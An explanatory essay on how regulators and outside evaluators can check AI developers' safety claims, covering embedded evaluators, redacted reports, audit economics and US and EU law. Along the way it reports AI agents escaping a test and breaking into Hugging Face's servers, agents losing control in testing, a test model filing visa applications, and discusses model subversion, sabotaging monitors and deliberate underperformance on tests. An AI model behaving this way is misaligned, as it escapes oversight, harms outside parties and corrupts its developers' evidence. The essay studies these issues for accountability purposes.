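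To check a developer's claims, evaluators sometimes need information about models the public cannot use. From August to October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate had risen 1.9 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an earlier company document had put the increase at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

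An evaluator can also reject a developer's argument without showing that its conclusion is false. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument, using some non-public material, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This leaves the claim unproven, so a regulator's belief should move back towards what it was before reading the report.

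### Apollo's four claims

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to work against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the list in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In plain terms, the claims are:

1. Training did not give the models a reason to subvert.
2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
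3. The models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, someone could detect it.

Starting from definite claims lets everyone see what would refute them. One clear case of an agent sabotaging its monitors would refute the third claim. A search that finds no such case supports the claim only to the extent that the search was likely to find one if any existed. Suppose OpenAI has a million records of internal use, 20 of which contain an attempt at subversion. An evaluator who reads 50,000 of them at random has a 36% chance of missing all 20. Reading 150,000 cuts that chance to about 4%.

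These figures hold only if the evaluator recognises an attempt when it sees one, so the third claim depends on the fourth. If a model's written reasoning no longer shows what it is doing, millions of clean records are poor evidence of good behaviour. An evaluator could test whether reviewers recognise subversion by planting known examples among the records and counting how many they catch.

Apollo's access is also limited to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods. A regulator might care more about something outside those claims, such as whether managers act on alerts. It would also need to know whether the findings still hold for the next model.

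### The September pledges

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" to his company. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later they should have "editorial independence", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

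Six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks for at least the following:

- Evaluators should be independent. Developers should not own them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
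- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak freely to the company's board and publish their evidence, apart from temporary redactions to protect a few interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
- Developers should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be able to survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

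Some of the signatories work for METR and Transluce, which would benefit from these terms. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yejin Choi, would not obviously benefit.

Anthropic and OpenAI were slower to give up control than their pledges suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One source said the companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals and had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

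### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Under terms it announced on 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

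Anthropic gives other evaluators less access and freedom. SecureBio is reviewing what the company's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons, and needs permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more after the review. It also plans an intermediate level at which evaluators could publish without approval.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can choose its priorities within that run, and has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce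 will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some.

The terms of four engagements show how much "embedded" can vary:

| Engagement | People and time | Contact with staff | Developer's control over publication |
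|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | One researcher each, three weeks | Some technical staff | Evaluators published a broad summary and could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted |
| METR's study of Anthropic's progress, August–October | About 11 weeks | About 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six staff, intended to be ongoing | Anthropic encourages staff to share | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
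| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Six staff, four months | Employees OpenAI has approved | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement bars Apollo from publishing information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

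This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, and it still lets Apollo use a remark as a tip, much as nuclear inspectors can use a secret satellite image to decide where to look. But some facts exist only in people's memories. If an engineer says a manager told her to ignore an alarm, there may be no document to find. OpenAI might refuse to attest to her story because it is wrong, confidential or embarrassing, and readers of Apollo's report would struggle to tell which.

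### Does OpenAI's programme fall short of the pledge?

Critics say the assessors' access falls short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that their access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She told NPR that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

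OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for assessing its safety claims.

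The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee with a question can usually ask whoever knows the answer. Anthropic's terms with METR show that a competing developer could offer something closer to that. OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the voluntary White House accord, and it may well be enough for that, since the accord asks for independent assessments but does not explain how they should work. Mowshowitz thinks the programme breaks Altman's promise, but he still considers the four organisations good choices and the investigations valuable.

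Approval also matters more for some questions than for others. Apollo can study training incentives from data and saved copies of a model without meeting many people. But to learn whether OpenAI ignored warnings, Apollo would need to hear from employees OpenAI had not thought of or had preferred not to suggest.

### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

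OpenAI said that the three researchers violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Security staff examined their phones and saw that some of them had set their messages with the outside researcher to disappear. OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but it did not say publicly what else they had done, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

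The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. Balesni said he was accused of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. All three had warned that new designs could make models harder to monitor, and they believed OpenAI was using the charge as a pretext. They urged the company, in a letter to its safety leadership, to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

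The public evidence does not settle who is right. People who leak secrets can be expected to use disappearing messages, but so can people who routinely keep private conversations private. OpenAI may be unable to describe the alleged leak without revealing the secret, and the researchers cannot easily rebut an accusation that nobody has spelled out. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but OpenAI signed with METR and three other organisations about six weeks later.

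Even if the dismissals were justified, they may have made outside evaluation harder. Suppose ten employees know about a flaw, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has a 97% chance of hearing about it. If employees become more cautious because they are unsure what they may say, and each has only a 5% chance of mentioning the flaw, the evaluator's chance falls to 40%. Written rules about what staff may tell evaluators would help, because cautious employees would not have to guess what they were allowed to say.

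### Why an evaluator might be mild

Evaluators can have reasons to hold back bad news. Payment is one, and it is fairly easy to remove. METR is funded by donations and takes no money for its risk assessments, although developers give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work for OpenAI resembles a contractor's, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests it values its independence.

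Relying on a developer for access can influence even an evaluator that cares only about safety. Suppose the evaluator expects to find one serious flaw a year for the next five years if the developer keeps letting it in. If publishing this year's flaw in full creates a 40% chance that the developer will end its access, the evaluator would lose two later discoveries on average by publishing. It might sincerely decide that a gentler report will do more good.

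A regulator should then be less reassured when the evaluator reports no problem. In the running example, the danger is severe with probability 0.2. Suppose the evaluator discovers a severe danger nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm:

| Share of its discoveries that the evaluator leaves out | Belief that the danger is severe after a reassuring report |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Half | 0.12 |
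| All | 0.20 |

Bad news from a lenient evaluator is still believable, because the evaluator had reasons to keep quiet. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report is therefore worth taking seriously, and is some evidence that METR's need for access has not stopped it from criticizing developers. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled is weaker evidence of independence. Although it alarmed people who fear that AI will escape control, it may have pleased investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

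#### Government testers

A government body does not depend on developers for business, and it may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators do not. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the complete attack worked about half the time. The UK's AISI has produced some of the best outside evidence on Mythos Preview.

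But both bodies had access to OpenAI under voluntary agreements, so they too could lose it. Governments also have interests of their own. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and a testing centre that answers to it may not welcome alarming results. Reports from two countries' testers would be more convincing than a report from one, since it is less likely that both governments want the same answer.

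#### Several evaluators at once

If four evaluators examined the same claim, and each had an independent 50% chance of finding and publishing a severe danger, there would be about a 6% chance that none of them would publish it. OpenAI's four organisations will provide less protection than this because they are mostly examining different things. Apollo and METR overlap most, since both will look for misbehaviour in training. Evaluators may also all miss the same problem if they all work from records the developer selected.

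Having several evaluators can protect each of them from retaliation, because a developer that expelled one after a harsh report would have to explain itself to the others. But if many organisations want the few places a developer offers, evaluators could write milder reports.

#### Who chooses the evaluator?

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. The comparison leaves out that regulators choose the bank inspectors, while Anthropic chose METR.

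Suppose two of ten qualified evaluators would leave out everything damaging and the other eight would leave out nothing. A developer that knows which is which can always pick one of the two, so a regulator that understands this should ignore a reassuring report and keep its belief at 0.20. If a third party picks the evaluator at random, the same report should lower that belief to about 0.07. The developer could also no longer reward mild reports with more work, especially if a common fund paid the evaluator.

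Even with random assignment, the developer would still control what the evaluator saw unless the law required it to give access. It could also legitimately object to an evaluator that was about to start work at a competitor. Few organisations can do this work, so a third party might have only three or four to choose from, all of which hope to stay on good terms with the developers.

### How to read a redacted report

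Redactions to an evaluator's report can be harmless. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 model, METR redacted details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, commenting on METR's behalf, said none of this affected its conclusions, so a reader could treat the report much like a complete one.

METR's November report on Anthropic is at the other extreme. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but it acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

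When an evaluator publishes a conclusion without the evidence, readers should trust it only as much as the evaluator's reliability warrants. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a danger is severe, and an evaluator then reports that it is. If the evaluator is right nine times in ten, whether the danger is severe or mild, the reader's probability should rise to 0.69. If the evaluator is right only six times in ten, it should rise to 0.27, which is too low to justify a concession in the running example. Published evidence would help outsiders judge which figure is closer. In this case, METR's own team disagreed about how to interpret what it had seen, so readers should consider a wide range of possibilities, as METR did with its range of 1.3 to 3.

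Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. This is a plausible case of the disclosure dilemma, since whatever is speeding up Anthropic's research would probably help its rivals too, but a company with only commercial motives would say the same thing.

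The less often a company redacts harmless passages, the more a redaction should worry the reader. Suppose the reader initially puts the probability of a severe danger at 0.2, and the company redacts 90% of passages that contain bad news about such a danger. If it also redacts 80% of the corresponding passages when the danger is mild, a redaction should raise the reader's probability only to 0.22. If it redacts just 20% of those, the probability should rise to 0.53. Rules that confine redactions to a few categories and let the evaluator object in public make it harder for a company to remove a passage only because it is embarrassing.

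Hidden redactions do more damage than visible ones. After their summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and published a short summary, but they were not free to say what OpenAI had removed. If a developer secretly deletes half of an evaluator's findings, a reassuring report is no better as evidence than one from an evaluator who leaves out half of them. The summary's reports of flaws are still credible. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

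A developer can also influence a report without removing any findings. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack, according to an account of Reuters' reporting in РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*. The researchers said their main conclusions remained. Tone still matters to readers who skim, and a list of redactions would not show changes to it.

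A regulator need not accept the same redactions as the public, because Anthropic's fear of helping its competitors is no reason to hide evidence from an agency that can keep it secret. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators eventually take serious, unresolved concerns to a government body, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full November report. Even that report would be incomplete, because Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews, so a regulator would also need a list of what METR asked for and did not get.

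## Which rules lead developers to report their results truthfully?

Outside evaluators can examine only part of what a developer knows, so regulators depend on developers to report the rest honestly. Rules can encourage honesty by penalizing lies, but badly designed rules can lead developers to run fewer tests or keep quiet about accidents.

### How often must a regulator check?

In the running example, a false warning wins a concession worth 30. Suppose the responder audits some warnings before it concedes, and an audit always finds the truth. A claimant caught lying gets no concession and pays a fine *F*. If *a* is the probability of an audit, a liar expects to gain:

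30 × (1 − *a*) − *F* × *a*

This falls to zero when *a* reaches 30 ÷ (30 + *F*), so lying doesn't pay if audits are at least that common.

| Fine for a false claim | Audit probability at which lying stops paying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 0.20 |
| 570 | 0.05 |

A regulator can therefore save money by raising the fine and auditing less, but it cannot keep raising the fine indefinitely. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and courts may refuse to impose an enormous fine for a small lie.

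The responder must also keep auditing after the lies have stopped. Suppose an audit costs it 5 and the fine of 120 goes to someone else. If it commits to auditing one warning in five, nobody lies, and it loses 6.2 on average, including 0.2 spent on audits. But once nobody lies, each audit wastes 5, so the responder is tempted to stop. If it cannot commit, about 5% of claimants facing a mild danger lie in equilibrium. One warning in six is then false, which is just enough to make an audit worth its cost, and the responder loses 7.2 on average. A legal requirement to audit a fixed share of reports would commit the responder to auditing.

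Catching developers who hide a danger takes more audits than catching those who exaggerate one, because the regulator has to check reassuring reports rather than warnings. If everyone is honest and 20% of developers face a severe danger, auditing one in five warnings means checking 4% of developers, while auditing one in five reassuring reports means checking 16%.

### When audits make mistakes

Suppose an audit exposes 80% of false warnings but wrongly judges 10% of true ones to be false. Because the audit misses some lies, the responder now has to audit 25% of warnings to deter lying with a fine of 120. An honest claimant has a 2.5% chance of losing the concession and paying the fine, so its average gain falls from 30 to 26.25.

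A larger fine doesn't change that average. If the responder raises the fine and audits just often enough to deter lying, honest claimants are wrongly fined less often but lose more each time. Their average loss is 30 multiplied by the rate of wrongful findings and divided by the rate at which audits expose lies, so it depends on how well an audit distinguishes a lie from the truth. If audits exposed 50% of false warnings and wrongly found 30% of true ones to be false, honest claimants would keep only 12 of their 30 on average, and those that lose more than 12 by warning would stay silent.

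A developer can also be honest but wrong, for example when it has good evidence of a danger that later turns out to be mild. A rule that punishes every mistaken warning would discourage such developers from giving warnings, so auditors should check what the developer knew when it made the claim.

### Checking only the larger claims

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend worked out when checks are worth their cost. A standard example is a loan to a borrower whose income the lender can see only by paying for an inspection. The borrower owes a fixed payment. The lender inspects only if the borrower says it cannot pay, and then takes whatever income there is.

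The borrower's payment must be the same for every report the lender accepts unchecked. If it were lower for some of them, the borrower would always choose the one with the lowest payment. For warnings, the same logic means that every unchecked claim must lead to the same concession.

Suppose severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the responder wants to concede an amount equal to the severity, and each check costs it 20. It could concede 20 to anyone who asks and check every claim for more. On average, it would then concede 2 too much and spend 16 on checks, for a total of 18, compared with 20 if it checked everyone. A regulator could likewise offer modest help to any developer that reports a danger, but insist on seeing evidence before doing anything expensive.

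This reasoning assumes that checks are accurate and that the responder will carry them out as promised. Townsend also recognised that checking at random can do better than always checking the same reports.

### A duty to disclose can discourage testing

If a regulator orders a developer to publish all its test results, the developer may prefer not to test, as Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985).

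Suppose a company wants permission to sell a product whose danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The company loses an amount equal to the regulator's estimate of the danger, and a test that reveals the true figure costs it 5.

- **Without a duty to disclose,** the regulator cannot tell whether a silent company has run a test, so it treats silence as bad news, as in unravelling. An untested company would look like one hiding a severity of 100. Every company therefore tests and shows its result, and loses 55 on average.
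- **With a duty that companies obey,** silence means that the company has not tested, so the regulator estimates the danger at 50. A company loses 50 if it does not test and 55 on average if it does, so nobody tests.

The duty saves each company 5 and leaves the regulator with no results. This happens only if companies obey the duty and the regulator does not penalise them for not knowing.

Less testing is not always a loss. Steven Shavell pointed out in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) that sellers who are allowed to hide bad results can have too much reason to test, since a good result still raises the price. He favoured requiring sellers to disclose their results. Sellers under this duty still have reason to test when a result would help buyers use the product better, because buyers will pay for that benefit. This argument applies less well to tests for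 dangerous capabilities. Most of the people a cyberattack would harm are not the developer's customers, so the developer earns little by protecting them.

Polinsky and Shavell described a trade-off in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). If firms already have information about risks, consumers are better off when firms must disclose it. But voluntary disclosure may be better overall, because firms will look for more information if they can keep quiet about what they find.

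Requiring testing as well as disclosure prevents a developer from choosing ignorance, but the test may not be worth its cost if the developer makes little effort. In the running example, a perfect test would save the responder 14 on average compared with never conceding. Suppose the required test costs 5. If it detects 70% of severe dangers and raises no false alarms, it saves the responder 9.8, well above its cost. If the developer makes so little effort that the test detects only 20%, it saves 2.8, which is less than the test costs.

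A duty to test therefore needs a standard of effort, such as how many attempts the model gets and with what tools. A standard written for last year's models may be too weak for this year's. A strict standard would also burden small developers whose models could not do much harm.

### Trial first, release later

Developers may also honestly disagree with a regulator about how dangerous a product is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) studies a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm its product will do to others. The regulator does not know exactly how optimistic the developer is.

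Economists often recommend a tax equal to the harm a product does to others. A simplified example shows why such a tax may fail here. Suppose a release would earn 30, and the harm will be either 10 or 90. Society thinks the two are equally likely, while the developer thinks there is only a 10% chance of the larger harm. A limited trial would reveal the size of the harm but cost 8.

| Plan | Average gain as society sees it | Average gain as the developer sees it, if taxed on actual harm |
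|---|---|---|
| Release now | −20 | 12 |
| Trial, then release only if the harm is 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

The tax makes the developer pay for all the harm, but the developer expects so little harm that it releases the product immediately. The regulator could instead tax the harm that society currently expects, which is 50 before the trial and either 10 or 90 after it. The developer would then wait, but it might experiment too much. The developer is almost sure that a trial will lower the tax, so it would pay up to 18 for a trial, while society values the information at only 10.

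Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages:

1. The regulator either approves the product or requires a trial, and sets the number of people who take part.
2. The regulator looks at what the trial found and either permits full release or withdraws the product.

In the example, the regulator would require the trial and permit release only if the harm turned out to be 10, so it would not need to know the developer's opinion. In the model itself, the regulator has to weigh the size of the trial, because a larger one is more likely to produce useful information but exposes more people to harm. Governments already regulate some products this way. Britain's financial regulator set up a "sandbox" for trials of new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have since done the same.

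The result depends on several assumptions. The trial's findings become public, so the developer cannot hide or edit them. The regulator acts in society's interest, and there is only one developer. The regulator can reverse an early release completely, which it could not do if the developer had published the model's weights or a thief had copied them. The harm comes from people using the product. This last assumption fails when harm occurs before there is a release for the regulator to approve, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

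The mechanism therefore deals with private opinions but not private results. For reports to be truthful, someone other than the developer would have to run or watch the trial. More competition may also make it harder for a regulator to get reliable information from firms that know more than it does, as in a model by Callander and Li that Guerreiro and colleagues cite.

### Keeping the test secret

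In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues asked how an evaluator should choose test questions when the developer knows about some abilities the evaluator has not thought of.

Suppose 100 tasks matter to society, and the evaluator knows 40 of them. If it publishes its list, the developer has reason to train its model only on those 40. Truong and colleagues proved that no fixed, published test can reliably avoid this problem. But if the evaluator keeps its list secret and picks a task from it at random, a developer that thinks any of the 100 could come up has reason to improve on all of them, including the 60 the evaluator doesn't know about.

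With this approach, the developer does what society wants if it thinks each task's chance of appearing matches the task's importance to society. The further its beliefs are from that, the worse the result may be. A developer that correctly guessed the list of 40 would again ignore the other tasks.

The list also becomes less secret over time, because each round of testing reveals something about it. Asking ten questions a round instead of one gives a steadier score but reveals the list ten times as fast. Truong and colleagues derived an upper limit on the damage this does when the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters. With 1,000 possible tasks and ten questions a round, the limit is about 9% of its maximum after ten rounds and 50% after 100. An evaluator can counter this by continually looking for important tasks it has missed and adding them to the list.

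These results concern what developers train their models to do, not whether developers report their results truthfully. They also assume that developers want high scores, but a developer may train its model to fail a test of dangerous capabilities. Secret, random questions should make this harder too, because the developer would have to remove the ability or make the model fail on a much wider range of questions. The proofs do not cover a model that recognises when it is being tested and deliberately underperforms.

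### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the models that require the most computation. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect in January 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act since August 2026.

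Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX voluntarily signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

| Rule | What developers must report or do | Who checks | Penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | The attorney general can investigate, but no outside audit is compulsory | Up to $1 million per violation |
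| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the financial regulator, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Test the riskiest models, keep records for the Commission and report serious incidents | The Commission, which can demand access and appoint experts | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
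| White House accord | Monitor models and fix problems | An internal team, an auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | None in the accord |

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws, but it also appears to require independent audits. If it does, it would address the main weakness of California's SB 53, which doesn't require anyone to confirm that a published summary matches the results behind it.

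SB 53 comes close to a duty to test. A large developer must describe how it assesses catastrophic risks and then follow that description, but it writes the description itself. The EU's duty is stricter because it requires testing that reflects the state of the art, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

Definitions also limit what developers must report. SB 53 covers incidents in which a model's weights are stolen or a developer loses control of a model, but only if someone is hurt or killed. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fit another of the law's categories, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

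The companies have begun to put the accord into practice. On 3 December they agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These dates make it easier to check whether a company has done what it agreed to do. But each company hires its own auditor, which creates the problem of evaluator independence described earlier.

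#### Are the fines large enough?

The audit formula can roughly compare these penalties. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would gain $100 million by hiding a result that would delay a release. If SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million were the only penalty, lying would pay unless the chance of being caught were above 99%. Under New York's maximum for repeated violations, that threshold would be about 97%. The EU could fine the developer up to $600 million, which would deter the lie if the chance of being caught were above about 14%.

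This comparison makes the state laws look weaker than they are. A single false report can contain several violations, and a developer caught lying may lose customers or face lawsuits. SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers, which raises the chance of detection. Still, California's maximum fine is small for companies of this size, so the law depends heavily on these other pressures.

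#### Is exaggeration covered?

SB 53 forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, which covers a developer that invents a danger as well as one that hides it. New York's law also punishes false statements of both kinds. The EU can fine a developer for giving incorrect or misleading information that overstates or understates a danger, but only in answers to the Commission's requests, not in interviews or advertisements.

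Exaggeration will be difficult to punish in practice. If a developer says its next model "could" threaten humanity, nobody can show that the forecast was false when made, whereas claiming that a model passed a test it failed is a false statement of fact. SB 53 also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Without such an exception, the law would deter sincere warnings too, for the same reason that inaccurate audits do.

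American investors have more protection against exaggeration, because securities law forbids misleading them about anything important to an investment decision. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. A developer that sold shares by overstating a model's abilities could face similar charges, even if it had presented those abilities as a danger.

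### The federal investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands, each more than 50 pages long. A source told the news site Axios that the FTC wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *Scoop*). The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to make senior executives testify. These demands gather evidence before a possible lawsuit and do not mean that the FTC has found any wrongdoing.

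The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a special law about AI. By asking for incident records and marketing materials, it can compare what a company knew with what it told the public. In principle, this could expose exaggeration as well as concealment. It could also make the voluntary accord partly enforceable, because the FTC has often treated broken public promises as deception.

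The White House has separately told developers to report incidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department website. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force responded that companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage, calling this a national security duty. Its announcement did not explain how the government would monitor compliance or punish a company that stayed silent, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Under the audit formula, a demand without checks or fines does not make hiding an incident unprofitable. Developers may comply anyway to stay on good terms with the government.

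### The states' lawsuits

At least twelve American states had sued OpenAI by late November 2026:

| State | Filed | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | June | ChatGPT harms users and is a public nuisance |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October | OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe, especially for children |
| Texas | October | ChatGPT gives harmful advice and is addictive to children |
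| California | 16 November | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public |
| Oregon | 17 November | OpenAI knowingly endangered children and misled parents |

Most of these cases concern harm to ChatGPT's users, not tests for dangerous capabilities. But they apply an old rule to a new industry: a company may break consumer protection law if it advertises its product as safe while knowing otherwise. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight October complaints share large identical passages. The complaints also mention the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the eight states want fines and court orders against misleading safety claims.

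Oregon is asking for at least $2.035 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). If the developer in the earlier example, who stood to gain $100 million from a lie, expected to pay $2.035 billion when caught, a 5% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. Lawsuits could therefore deter false statements more effectively than SB 53's fines, but only if states win them.

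California's case bears most directly on test results. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint's first page cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. California wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the alleged practices.

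California's attorney general also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If this is accurate, even a legal order may not quickly give a regulator the information a developer has.

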